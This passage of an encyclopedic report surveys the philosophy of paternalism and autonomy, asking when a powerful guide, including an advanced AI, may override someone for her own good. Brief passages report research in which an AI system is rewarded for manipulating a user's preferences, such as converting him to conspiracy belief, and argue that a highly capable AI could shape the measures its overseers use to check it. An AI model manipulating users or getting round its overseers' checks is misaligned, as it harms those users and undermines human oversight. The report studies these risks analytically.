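# Paternalism and Autonomy When a Powerful Agent Guides or Corrects Others

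## What paternalism is and what a guide's power changes

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, for that person's own good. Standard examples are laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and a doctor who keeps a grim diagnosis from a patient. The word comes from the Latin *pater*, father. *Paternalism* (Grill 2012) traces its use to the late nineteenth century, when people applied it to kings and their subjects, factory owners and their workers, and even owners and their slaves. Philosophers now use it for benevolent restraint of any kind, whether or not one party holds power over the other. In most of the hardest cases, though, one party does. This report uses "guide" to mean the more powerful agent that protects, advises, corrects or overrides someone.

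The modern debate over paternalism starts from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. The subject revived after a British committee recommended in 1957 that homosexual acts between consenting adults be decriminalised, and Patrick Devlin and H. L. A. Hart argued over the proposal. Hart took the liberal side but thought Mill too optimistic about how well people judge their own interests. In the 1970s and 1980s the American philosophers Gerald Dworkin and Joel Feinberg drew distinctions that most writers still use. Behavioural economists later reopened the debate. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* divides current writers into three groups: coercive paternalists, who favour mandates and bans; libertarian paternalists, who prefer warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment; and antipaternalists. Writers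 on artificial intelligence have recently taken up the subject too. *Positive Alignment* (2026), on AI systems that aim to support human flourishing, asks when such a system may resist what a user says they want for the sake of their longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good.

### Three conditions and some sleeping pills

A common starting point is the definition that Dworkin gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing (or omitting) Z when:

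1. Z interferes with the liberty or autonomy of Y;
2. X acts without Y's consent;
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some other way promote Y's interests, values or good.

In his early 1970s essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin wrote only of interference with liberty of action. The newer wording also covers lies and withheld information, which matter a good deal in medicine.

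X can meet the second condition without going against a refusal, since Y may not know that anything is happening. But if Y genuinely consents, X's act is not paternalistic, or barely so. Odysseus told his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore whatever he ordered once the Sirens began to sing. Grill reports that philosophers either deny that the sailors acted paternalistically or treat the case as Odysseus's paternalism towards himself.

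The third condition is hard to apply when motives are mixed. Rhode Island's Supreme Court upheld a helmet law because injured riders might become dependent on public support, a reason unrelated to the riders' own good. Dworkin thought the court's reasoning dubious, but the example shows how hard it is to find a law that rests on paternalistic reasons alone. Some philosophers therefore call reasons, rather than actions, paternalistic.

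Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest. Suppose a wife hides her sleeping pills from her husband, who may be suicidal. She does it for his sake and without asking him. But he had no claim to her pills and nobody has forced him to do anything, so it is unclear what liberty of his she has interfered with.

Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, uses two cases to show the difficulty of defining paternalism as a violation of rights. Fatima is losing her hearing at loud concerts and ignores her doctors' advice to wear earplugs. In the first case, her friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her from going. In the second, she plans to take Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. Rob violates her property rights only in the first case, yet many people would call both acts paternalistic without hesitating. Anyone who defines paternalism as requiring a rights violation must either exclude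 the second case or find another right that Rob violates in it.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's definition of paternalism emphasizes judgment rather than liberty. On her definition, which Groll quotes, A acts paternalistically toward B by substituting A's judgment or agency for B's, over B's own interests or matters legitimately within B's control, because A regards A's as in some respect superior. Hiding the pills may well qualify, since the husband's survival is surely among his own interests. But the definition leaves open how far a person's legitimate control extends, which Grill, after reviewing both approaches, calls "largely an unsolved puzzle".

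Groll's own answer depends on motive. He argues that a competent person has a right to be the only one who acts solely for that person's good. Anyone else needs authorisation, which a friend giving a birthday present can usually assume. Rob therefore wrongs Fatima whichever keys he hides. The wife also acts paternalistically, but she does not wrong her husband if depression has taken away his competence.

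A wide reading of "interference" is more useful when the guide is powerful. An agent that owns the pills, the car and the road can steer people's choices without touching anything that belongs to them, so a reading limited to trespass would leave out most of what it does.

### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official or anyone else may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". Mill's reason is that liberty means doing what one wishes, and the person does not wish to fall into the water. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks that only the person crossing can judge whether his errand is worth the risk. Others may warn him but not hold him back, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

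Dworkin retells the story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with a walker who speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. Mill infers what the walker wants and acts on that, but Dworkin's soft paternalist grabs him to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and wants to die, a soft paternalist must let him go on. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to stop him even then. So soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice may not be voluntary and informed, while hard paternalism sometimes also permits overriding choices that are both.

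Weak paternalism allows a guide to correct only the means a person chooses to reach their own ends, while strong paternalism also allows the guide to override the ends. Dworkin gives the example of a man about to jump out of a window. A weak paternalist may restrain him if he expects to float gently to the ground, but only a strong paternalist may restrain him if he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

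The two distinctions cross. Picture a woman who wants above all to get home safely, knows that the planks are rotten, and starts across anyway out of impatience. To hold her back serves her own end, which makes it weak paternalism, but it overrides an informed and voluntary choice, which makes it hard. With a delirious man who is trying to drown himself it is the other way round: the rescuer opposes his end, though the choice is hardly voluntary. (Older texts need care here. The lecture notes *Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law* give Feinberg's position as "weak paternalism", and what they describe is now usually called soft.)

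A person's ends are also not always clear. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe describes Mr. R., a 42-year-old rider who is paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator after a fall. A few days after the accident, with full decisional capacity, he asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse his request. Refusing would override his present end, which looks like strong paternalism, but the intern appeals to values that Mr. R. himself has long held. Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism. A physician who transfuses a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken is not appealing to the patient's own values, and Ben-Moshe calls this external paternalism.

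### Autonomy as an ability and as a right

Both sides in these disputes claim to care about autonomy, but they often mean different things by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists four meanings that Feinberg distinguished: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself. Arguments about a guide mainly concern the capacity and the rights.

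Autonomy as an ability comes in degrees and varies from one part of life to another, so an addicted smoker may run the rest of her life well. Autonomy can also mean a right to decide, which does not come in degrees. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) sets out Feinberg's view that "sovereignty is an all or nothing concept": the state may not coerce a competent person for her own good in a voluntary, self-regarding matter, however great the harm or slight the coercion. Feinberg does not weigh the harm at all because, as *Joel Feinberg and the justification of hard paternalism* explains, he denies that harm to oneself from a sufficiently voluntary choice is ever a good reason for a criminal prohibition.

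A person needs enough ability for self-direction to have a right to it. Most adults have enough and young children do not, but among people above that threshold, a clever person has no more of the right than a dull one. A guide who treats autonomy as an ability can defend a restriction today by arguing that it will increase the person's self-direction later, but a right to autonomy rules out that kind of trade-off. Mill's refusal to enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery is roughly a trade-off of this kind, as is a ban on drugs that destroy the mind.

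### What changes as the guide grows stronger

Here are four examples of a powerful agent guiding others. A parent sends a child to bed when the child would rather stay up. A doctor decides how much to tell a frightened patient. A colonial trustee justifies governing a people by saying they are not yet fit to govern themselves, and also decides when they are fit. An advanced AI advises someone every day, knows more than she does about nearly everything, and has learned what persuades her.

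The stranger at Mill's bridge knows one fact that the walker doesn't and could explain it in a sentence, so Mill can prefer warnings to force. A doctor's knowledge is harder to pass on, and in the extreme case no explanation is enough. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) distinguishes opacity, which better tools for inspecting an AI system might fix, from incomprehensibility, where people could see every step of the reasoning and still be unable to follow it. A guide whose reasoning people cannot follow can warn them only by asking for their trust. Superior knowledge also does not settle who may decide. Rost, following the philosopher David Estlund, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a right to rule from knowing best.

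A powerful guide can also change what people want, and then it may no longer need to override them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could happen without malice. In its toy model, an AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now rates the first exposure at −100, but as a believer he would rate each later one at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him and keep him converted.

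Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences does not solve the problem, because if he starts as a believer, the system will keep feeding him conspiracies indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either erred towards undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. These results come from stylised models and do not measure how much real assistants influence people. They do show that "give people what they want" is an incomplete instruction for any guide that influences what people want.

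*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a person's preferences can change, with a budget *B* for the total change over some period and a ceiling δ<sub>max</sub> on the change in any single step. The ceiling would slow a manipulator and a good teacher equally, so someone must still judge which changes are for the worse.

It also matters whether people can refuse the guide, check it or leave. A patient can ask for a second opinion, and a small child, who cannot leave, will grow up. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies an old example from republican political thought to AI: a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could at any moment. Republicans call subjection to another's unchecked power to interfere "domination", and they count it as unfreedom even if the power is never used.

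Rost argues that a benevolent superintelligence would dominate people in this sense if they had no effective way to contest what it did. Ordinary institutions survive a gap in expertise because the checks on them are partly independent. A central bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but the bank still answers to legislators, who can replace its leaders. Rost argues that these checks fail together when a guide is far more capable than its overseers. Each check relies on the overseers' ability to judge the guide's performance, and the guide may be able to shape the measures they use. The argument concerns a single hypothetical system, and Rost allows that several systems checking one another might change the result.

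### The principles that compete

Philosophers and, more recently, AI researchers have offered six main principles for a guide in this position.

1. Never override: a competent adult's voluntary choice about their own life stands, whatever it costs them.
2. Override only defective choices: the guide may step in when a choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out.
3. Maximise welfare: the guide may intervene whenever doing so brings the person more good than harm.
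4. Follow the person's idealised wishes: the guide does what the person would want with a fuller imagination and more coherent values.
5. Build capacity: the guide may intervene only to protect or increase the person's ability to direct their own life.
6. Keep the guide accountable: whatever else it does, the people under it must be able to contest its decisions, correct it and remove it.

Some of these combine easily. Feinberg held the first two together, and accountability can be added to any of the others. The capacity-building rule is older than its modern wording suggests. Richard Arneson, in *Mill versus Paternalism*, reads Dworkin's early essay as concluding roughly that a restriction may be justified if it heightens a person's ability to lead a rationally ordered life. Mill knew a political form of the idea, which he called "an education of restraint". He thought that nobody who valued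 freedom would accept it for the labouring classes until every effort to govern them as free people had failed.

Suppose the walker knows that the bridge will collapse and says that he wants to die. Under the first principle, others must let him go on. Under the second, someone may hold him long enough to learn whether he means it. A welfare-maximiser would ask how good the rest of his life would be, and a follower of idealised wishes would ask what he would want on calmer reflection. The accountability principle settles only who may later demand a justification from the rescuer. The capacity-building rule seems to favour holding him, since he cannot direct his life if he is dead, but the same reasoning would apply to mountaineers and smokers. Somebody also has to decide whether he already has enough capacity to be left alone. If the guide decides that too, it is hard to see how the rule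 restrains the guide.

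## Why overriding someone for their own good may be wrong

When Rob hides Fatima's car keys to save her hearing, he means well and may be right about the risk. Many people will still feel that he owes her an apology. Philosophers disagree about why, and even about who bears the burden of proof. Dworkin points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that paternalism interferes with liberty, which seems to put the burden on the paternalist, but also aims to do someone good, which seems to put it on whoever objects.

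Rob is an ordinary friend and could be mistaken. To see which explanations depend on that, suppose Fatima has a guide that wants only her good and whose forecasts are correct. It knows from her hearing tests that another year of loud concerts will leave her deaf, and it has known her long enough to predict how much she will mind. Fatima is a competent adult, and the guide has told her all this, but she is going anyway. May the guide hide the keys?

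### Mill's two arguments

Mill's best-known argument is about knowledge.

1. Interfering with people for their own good makes sense only if it is likely to leave them better off.
2. People know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, and they care more about how their lives go.
3. Other people have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case.
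4. So interference will usually do more harm than good.

Mill writes in *On Liberty* (chapter "Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual") that when it comes to their own feelings and circumstances, "the most ordinary man or woman" has "means of knowledge ..." anyone else's.

The second and third premises compare a person with whoever wants to interfere, so their truth depends on who that is. They are stronger against a distant magistrate than against a devoted spouse, and Mill himself makes an exception for "strong personal attachment" when he says how little other people care. The argument gets weaker the more a guide knows about the person, and both premises are false for Fatima's new guide, which knows her well and does not need to rely on general assumptions.

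The argument also has a gap even when the guide is ordinary, because people can know what they want without knowing how to get it or having the willpower to do it. Bill Glod, who has written a book against paternalism, gives its defenders' example of a heavy smoker who badly wants to live to see his grandchildren. The smoker may know exactly what he wants and still be less likely to get it than if somebody forced him to quit.

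Part of Mill's case still holds as an argument about rules. Dworkin notes that if paternalism occasionally does good but nobody can pick out those occasions in advance, a rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best results, should want a rule against all paternalism. Many guides feel sure that they know better, and Fatima cannot easily tell whether hers does. But the argument depends on this ignorance, and it would no longer hold if people had a reliable way to tell which guides to believe.

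Mill's second argument is about the value of choosing. He thought a person's own way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is best in itself. On this view, living by one's own choices is part of what makes a life good, so a guide who overrides someone takes away some of that good even when the guide is right about everything else. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) quotes Mill's claim that choosing a plan of life takes observation, judgment and discrimination, and that sticking to the decision then takes self-control. Mill thought people who let the world choose for them need only "ape-like imitation".

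However much the guide knows, this loss remains, but a knowledgeable guide can take it into account. It might conclude that thwarting Fatima's choice for an evening harms her a little and that fifty years of deafness would harm her a great deal. To reject that conclusion, one would have to say that overriding people can never improve their lives. Dworkin compares this claim to the view that nobody becomes better off by floating in a tank that supplies wonderful experiences. The claim may be plausible about a whole life run by somebody else, but it is hard to believe about being made to wear a seat belt.

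### Whose decision it is

Feinberg refuses to do the calculation at all. His argument, which Groll quotes, can be set out like this:

1. A person's life belongs to her and to no one else.
2. Whoever a thing belongs to must be the one to decide what happens to it, "for better or worse", so long as the decision does not directly violate other people's interests.
3. So anyone who takes such a decision away from her wrongs her, however much good it does her.

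The argument from sovereignty does not depend on how well a person decides. A neighbour who knows far more than she does about roses still has no right to replant her garden. Likewise, a guide has no right to override her decisions, however intelligent the guide is.

This protection has two drawbacks. It is all or nothing, so it covers trivial matters as fully as matters of life and death. Somebody also has to decide what falls within the domain. If Fatima goes deaf, her family's lives will change too, and Groll raises the worry that almost no action concerns only the person who does it.

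Groll avoids the border by asking why the guide acts. He proposes that competent people have a right to be the only ones who act solely for their own good. He considers three possible connections between hard paternalism and rights: it might always violate a right, it might be presumed to violate one until someone shows otherwise, or it might often be harmless and be wrong in the remaining cases because it violates a right. He defends the first and strongest connection, but he does not think the right has to be absolute. On his view, hard paternalism is always "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that the paternalism always counts against the act, though a grave enough danger could outweigh it.

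Groll leaves open where this right comes from, and the answer matters a lot when the guide is superior. If the right exists because it protects important interests, the guide can reply that in Fatima's case hiding the keys would protect those interests better, and the argument about who knows best starts again. If she has the right because she is a rational being who can set her own ends, the guide's superior knowledge doesn't justify overriding her, because she has that standing whether or not she uses it well.

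### Taking over someone's judgment

Shiffrin defines paternalism as substituting one's own judgment or agency for another's. She argues that this is wrong in one respect, even if nobody loses any liberty, because the attitude behind it disrespects a competent adult's capacity to run her own affairs.

Begon, in *Recent Work on Paternalism*, gives some of Shiffrin's examples. In one, a person refuses to help another build shelves because it would be good for the other to learn carpentry. In another, a conference participant interrupts someone's question to phrase it more eloquently. The interruption is not meant for the questioner's good, and Begon reports that few philosophers share Shiffrin's intuitions about such cases.

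Shiffrin thinks that reasoned persuasion shows proper respect because it leaves the decision with the person being persuaded. George Tsai has argued that this depends on how the persuader does it. Someone who offers many relevant reasons while pressing for a quick answer can leave the other person no chance to think. A guide that could always produce another good argument would have to be careful not to do this.

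On Shiffrin's definition, the guide only has to regard its judgment as superior, whether or not it is, so Fatima's guide is as open to the complaint as Rob. Groll suspects, however, that the word "substitute" reintroduces an appeal to rights. When an ice hockey coach substitutes one player for another, the new player takes nothing that belonged to the old one. Replacing Fatima's judgment with the guide's is objectionable only if the decision was rightfully hers to make.

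Jonathan Quong's account is about equal standing. On his definition, a guide acts paternalistically when it tries to improve someone's welfare or promote her interests or values, and does so because of a negative judgment about her ability to manage the matter well herself, assuming that she has the relevant information. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Adults are free and equal partly because each can form, revise and rationally pursue their own idea of a good life.
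2. To act on a negative judgment about someone's ability to do this is to treat her, at least for the moment, as though she lacked it.
3. So paternalism denies her standing as a free and equal person.

Quong gives the example of refusing to lend someone £50 for fear that they will spend it on heroin. The refusal does not interfere with anything that belongs to them, but it is based on a low opinion of their ability to run their own life.

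Quong does not count missing information as a defect. Intervening because someone blamelessly lacks a fact involves no negative judgment about her, so the stranger at Mill's bridge is not paternalistic in Quong's sense. Fatima's guide, however, has already told her everything, so it must be judging her reasoning or her willpower. The definition is harder to apply to a guide whose reasons no human being could follow. If we say that the person merely lacks information, the guide can override her without being paternalistic, and Quong's complaint no longer applies even though the gap between them is at its widest. If we say that she lacks an ability, the complaint still applies, but it applies to everyone, since no human has that ability.

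Cholbi agrees with Shiffrin and Quong that paternalism intrudes on a person's rational will, and adds that some intrusions go deeper than others. He divides the will into three powers: recognition, the power to see an end as worth considering; discrimination, the power to choose among recognised ends; and satisfaction, the power to carry out the choice. He imagines a recovered alcoholic who wants to keep her adult child from drinking. She might interfere with his recognition by trying to keep him from ever learning that alcohol has any appeal, steering him to dry restaurants and changing the channel when advertisements for alcohol come on. She might interfere with his discrimination by exaggerating the dangers of drinking. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she might interfere with satisfaction by concealing a call from a hard-drinking friend inviting him to a bar.

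All three methods involve deception, but Cholbi thinks the first is the worst and the last the mildest, because what a person recognises determines what he can choose, and what he chooses determines what counts as success. Interfering with recognition therefore takes over more of who he is, and it also shows more mistrust. A deeper intrusion needs a greater benefit to justify it, and a conscientious paternalist should use the least intrusive method that will work.

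By this measure, hiding Fatima's keys is a fairly mild intrusion. Lying to her about how fast her hearing will fail would be worse, and arranging her life so that she never came across live music would be worst of all. The ranking matters for powerful guides because one that controls what people see may find the worst method the easiest, and its targets will never know what to complain about. Cholbi does not claim that the ranking settles which act is worse overall. Tying someone to a chair so that she can't eat a dessert may be worse overall than misleading her about how good it is, even though the lie interferes more deeply with her will.

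Van Oosterum, in *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, doubts Cholbi's ranking, which treats blocking recognition as worse than blocking satisfaction. Suppose that doctors want to give a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion that is not needed to save his life. They could hypnotise him so that he never thinks about transfusions, or so that he cannot move. The first method blocks recognition and the second blocks only satisfaction, yet the second seems at least as bad. Van Oosterum suggests that the importance of the end to the person may matter more than which power the guide interferes with. Cholbi partly anticipates this objection. He means his ranking to compare ways of interfering with the same end, and he grants that being kept from one's church may be worse than any interference with one's choice of pasta.

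### When the low opinion is true

One objection to the argument from disrespect is that the guide's low opinion of someone's judgment may be justified. Suppose Fatima really is bad at weighing a distant loss against tonight's pleasure, and the guide has excellent evidence of it. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, objects to Quong, as Conly and Hanna have done, that it is hard to see how acting on a justified judgment can be wrong merely because of the judgment's content. Peter de Marneffe argues that governments replace citizens' judgment with their own whenever they set a speed limit, and that this may imply only that people make the mistakes everybody makes, not that anyone is stupid.

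This criticism of the insult theory seems right. Groll, who once defended a version of the theory, says that its critics have more or less convinced him. But the objection to paternalism does not depend on its being insulting. David Enoch, whose argument Begon summarises, holds that the wrong lies in acting on a belief about someone's abilities, not in holding that belief when the evidence supports it. A person's autonomy gives others what philosophers call an exclusionary reason, a reason to leave a consideration out of a decision even though it is true and relevant.

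Exclusionary reasons also apply in other settings. A judge may have to ignore hearsay even when he is sure it is accurate. An election official must count a voter's ballot even if he knows she has misunderstood every party's programme. If he throws it away, he wrongs her, even though he is right that she misunderstood. Similarly, Fatima's guide may believe that she is choosing badly and tell her so, but it may not treat her poor judgment as a reason to decide for her.

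In earlier work that Begon discusses, Groll distinguishes between giving someone's will a great deal of weight and letting it settle the matter. A relative who decides for an incompetent patient may conclude that an operation is not worth it because the patient dreads it so much. A competent patient could fairly resent the same weighing, even if it led to the outcome he wanted, because his refusal should have ended the discussion. A doctor who fears a refusal and operates before the patient wakes up has wronged him, even if the patient would have agreed. The same objection applies to a very considerate version of Fatima's guide. If it leaves the keys where they are because it concludes that thwarting her would hurt her more than deafness, the guide has still made the decision, even though she gets to go to the concert.

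Cholbi argues that a guide should ignore what it knows because respect means deferring to a rational agent's will as her own, and that people can misuse any ability worth respecting. He borrows from Ian Carter the idea of "opacity respect", which asks us not to look behind the face that people present to the world. A guide that cannot help seeing more can still comply, since Carter asks only that it not count what it sees among its reasons. When someone falls below a minimum of rational ability, the aim changes from respecting her agency to protecting or restoring it. Cholbi's answer therefore depends heavily on where that minimum lies and who tests for it.

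Turner thinks paternalism threatens people's social standing rather than their moral status, and that this makes state paternalism better than paternalism between individuals. A general law singles nobody out, so it carries less stigma than a friend's intervention, provided officials do not look down on the people they govern. A guide that fits its interventions to each person's weaknesses loses this advantage.

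### The case for overriding

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) and Jason Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* (2018) defend coercive paternalism at length. Conly argues that people are often irrational in ways that care and introspection cannot fix, and that their errors and weak wills keep them from what they most want. A ban or mandate that helps them get it serves their own values rather than someone else's. The standard example is a smoker who wants to live to enjoy time with his grandchildren.

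Hanna takes the usual objections to paternalism one at a time and tries to show that they fail. Glod, drawing on his book, sets out replies that a defender of paternalism can make. One objection is that paternalism is disrespectful. The defender can reply that we respect people for their rational capacities, so rescuing someone from a rare and ruinous decision respects what is best in her. Another objection is that paternalism imposes values on people. The defender can reply that if a motorcyclist has no reason for refusing a helmet except obstinacy, a helmet law takes away nothing she cares about.

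The most ambitious reply appeals to rights. Rights already give way when someone would otherwise do great harm to others, so this reply needs to explain why they should never give way to stop people doing great harm to themselves. Self-ownership does not explain this, because owning something does not always permit harming it. People may smash their own dustbins because dustbins matter very little, but they may not torture their own pets, and a person matters more than a pet. The risk of abuse is not enough to rule out paternalism either, since police forces abuse traffic laws to raise money and few people want to abolish those laws.

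In *Joel Feinberg and the justification of hard paternalism*, Arneson criticizes Feinberg's refusal to count harm to oneself as a reason for prohibition. Arneson once defended an even stricter antipaternalism than Feinberg's, but changed his mind. He objects to the sharp line Feinberg draws between voluntary and nonvoluntary choices. Voluntariness comes in degrees, along several scales at once, but Feinberg's protection from interference is either complete or absent. If two people make almost identical choices to ruin themselves, one just voluntary enough to be protected and the other just short of it, then on Feinberg's view others may save only the second.

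Arneson also imagines a teenager who overreacts to a moderate setback and decides to kill himself. Stopping him would frustrate his self-determination very slightly and might save the rest of his life. Feinberg's defenders can say that such a choice is not voluntary. But this reply risks making "nonvoluntary" mean "terrible", and the soft paternalist would then be overriding choices because they are bad, as the hard paternalist does, while denying it.

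Arneson's most uncomfortable argument is that a rule against paternalism benefits people who choose well and harms those who choose badly, who are often worse off to begin with. He calls antipaternalism "an ideology of the good choosers". The argument is stronger when the guide is better, because a ban on its interventions would do the most harm to the people who most need them.

In *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, Edmundson (2005) replies on Feinberg's behalf that Arneson understates the drawbacks of hard paternalism. One drawback, he argues, comes from Arneson's idea that human life has a kind of secular sanctity. To use this idea against self-harm, Arneson needs an "ideal-regarding" notion of interests, under which something can be in a person's interest because it meets an ideal, regardless of what she wants. Edmundson grants that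 this notion fits our intuitions about particular cases and that the drawback may be worth accepting.

How much of this helps Fatima's guide depends on why she is going to the concert. If she values her hearing more than the music but can't resist going, Conly's argument applies in full. But if she has thought it over and would rather have a year of concerts than keep her hearing, hiding the keys doesn't serve her goals, and Conly's argument doesn't justify it. The guide would need an argument like Arneson's, and its superior knowledge would be of limited use in making one. Knowing exactly how hearing fails, and even how much she will miss it, does not establish that she is wrong to make the trade.

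The arguments for overriding people for their own good seriously weaken Feinberg's absolute ban. They do less to weaken the view that overriding is always pro tanto wrong, because Cholbi and Groll already accept that a large enough benefit can justify it. The remaining dispute is mostly about how large the benefit must be. For small restrictions, de Marneffe would drop even the presumption against overriding, since a seat belt law hardly threatens anyone's status as an independent adult.

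### A later self with other ends

Fatima at twenty-five may prefer the music, and the guide may know that at fifty she will not. This suggests a different argument for hiding the keys:

1. A guide may stop one person from seriously harming another who has not agreed to it.
2. Harm to oneself is different because the person who makes the choice is also the one who pays for it.
3. Over decades, someone's character and aims can change so much that she is related to her later self almost as she is to another person.
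4. So a guide may sometimes stop her from seriously harming that later self.

The third premise comes from Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in our concern for our own future is psychological connection, which comes in degrees. The medical ethicist Dominic Wilkinson has used the idea to argue for protecting patients from their present decisions, and van Oosterum uses it to argue against Cholbi. Suppose the recovered alcoholic's son starts to drink and fifty years later has a failing liver and a damaged mind. Hiding alcohol's appeal from him when he was young would have been the gravest kind of intrusion on Cholbi's scale. Van Oosterum thinks it would not have been wrong, because it would have protected an older man who was barely the same person as the youth.

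Mill's argument from knowledge offers no defence here. Fatima knows by introspection what she values now, but she has to forecast what she will value at fifty, as anyone else would, and the guide is better at forecasting.

One might answer that her later selves are hers to shape. Van Oosterum replies that every choice is made by a person at a particular time, and asks why the person at one time should get to determine the life of the person at another. A different answer is that, if the later self is so different, protecting her is ordinary prevention of harm to others rather than paternalism. Van Oosterum says that a guide may act for both reasons at once and still be acting paternalistically. That is true, but it weakens the objection. If concern for the later person is what justifies the interference, Cholbi, Quong and Groll can still claim that it is wrong to override someone for her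 own sake.

Van Oosterum's final, more modest proposal is that harm to a much-changed later self may weaken the reason against interfering without itself being a reason to interfere. Similarly, a half-price offer strengthens a coffee drinker's reason to visit a café but gives no reason to someone who hates coffee. The proposal seems about right for deafness or addiction, where the harm is severe and lasting. Unless it is limited in some such way, the argument would also cover marriage, having children and most careers, since all of these bind a later person who may want something else.

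Fatima's later self is also not wiser merely because she comes later. Going to the concerts would leave Fatima worse off at fifty, but the intervention would leave her worse off at twenty-five, and the guide needs a reason to favor one over the other. It also must not have shaped the later wishes it appeals to. The system in Carroll and colleagues' model could turn Bob into someone who welcomed what it had done to him. A guide that advises Fatima every day for twenty-five years will have helped shape what she wants at fifty, and it may be unable to tell what she would have wanted without its advice.

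## Testing whether a person's choice should stand

Most arguments against hiding Fatima's keys assume she is a competent adult. Feinberg protects only choices that are voluntary enough, and Cholbi defers only to people above a minimum of rational ability. Anyone who accepts such a view needs a test for which choices qualify. Whoever runs that test gains a good deal of power, because a guide that is not allowed to override competent choices can still get its way by judging a choice incompetent.

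### Stopping someone to find out

In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg describes a policeman who sees John Doe about to chop off his own hand with an axe. The policeman may use force at once, because hardly anyone in his right mind would choose to do that. Doe then goes before a tribunal, which judges only whether the choice is really his, however unwise it may be. The tribunal starts by presuming that the choice was not voluntary, but must let evidence overturn that presumption. If it finds that Doe is calm, competent and free, and he still wants to cut off his hand, the state has to let him.

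For Feinberg, a person takes a risk fully voluntarily when she knows all the relevant facts and acts without coercion or compulsion. A choice can be less voluntary because of neurotic compulsion, misinformation, excitement or impetuousness, judgment clouded by something like alcohol, or immature or defective reasoning. A man who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, thinking it is salt, makes one of the least voluntary kinds of choice. Feinberg thinks such choices are as alien to the person as someone else's would be, so a rescuer can block them without infringing the person's autonomy.

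A defect in a person's choice justifies interference only if there is also good reason to think the choice dangerous. A drunk should be allowed to walk home along a safe road, even if his choice is no more voluntary than that of a drunk who heads for Mill's unsafe bridge.

Feinberg applies the standard to a Mr Roe, who asks his doctor for a drug that will harm him. If Roe denies that the drug is harmful, the state backs the doctor, because Roe is mistaken about what he would be taking. If Roe says he wants the drug because it is harmful, his choice is so odd that the state may presume something is wrong with him until he convinces a panel otherwise. Feinberg finds the third case the most troublesome, in which Roe says he knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it. If the drug gives an hour of mild euphoria followed by a violent death, the state may again presume that the choice is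 not voluntary. If the drug is more like tobacco, the state may not presume this, because plenty of normal people knowingly run such risks. It may then keep confronting users with the medical facts, and perhaps tax the drug, but it may not ban it. By this standard, Fatima's guide may remind her about her hearing tests as often as it chooses, but it may not interfere with the keys.

In his later work, Feinberg asks only that a choice be "voluntary enough". As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the justification of hard paternalism*, this standard depends on how large and irreversible the threatened harm is. A slightly drunk man's decision to buy an ugly lamp may be voluntary enough even if his decision to have a vasectomy would not be.

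Arneson doubts that respect for self-rule leads to this standard. Someone who races his car down a foggy road on an impulse may be acting entirely in character, and may like being that sort of person. Feinberg compares a person's sovereignty to a nation's, but a sovereign nation is free to wreck its economy by following a false theory, and nobody thinks its neighbours may send in troops to stop it while it reconsiders. The objection is stronger against some items on Feinberg's list than others. Stopping the man with the arsenic serves his own purpose, because he is not doing what he means to do. But the driver is acting as he intends, so a soft paternalist who stops him needs some further reason to count impetuousness as a defect rather than a character trait.

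### Four abilities and an infected foot

Doctors usually have to judge a doubtful choice without a tribunal. Many use an account by Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, which Pugh (2020) describes and criticises in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*. On this account, a patient has decision-making capacity if she can understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to her, reason with it, and express a choice. She either has capacity or lacks it, but the judgment covers only one decision, so a patient who cannot follow the options for treating a cancer may still be able to decide about surgery on a broken bone.

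In *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, Godwin (2020) imagines a 42-year-old patient with a badly infected foot. The patient has a 50% chance of surviving with antibiotics alone and a 99% chance with amputation, but would rather take the risk than lose the foot.

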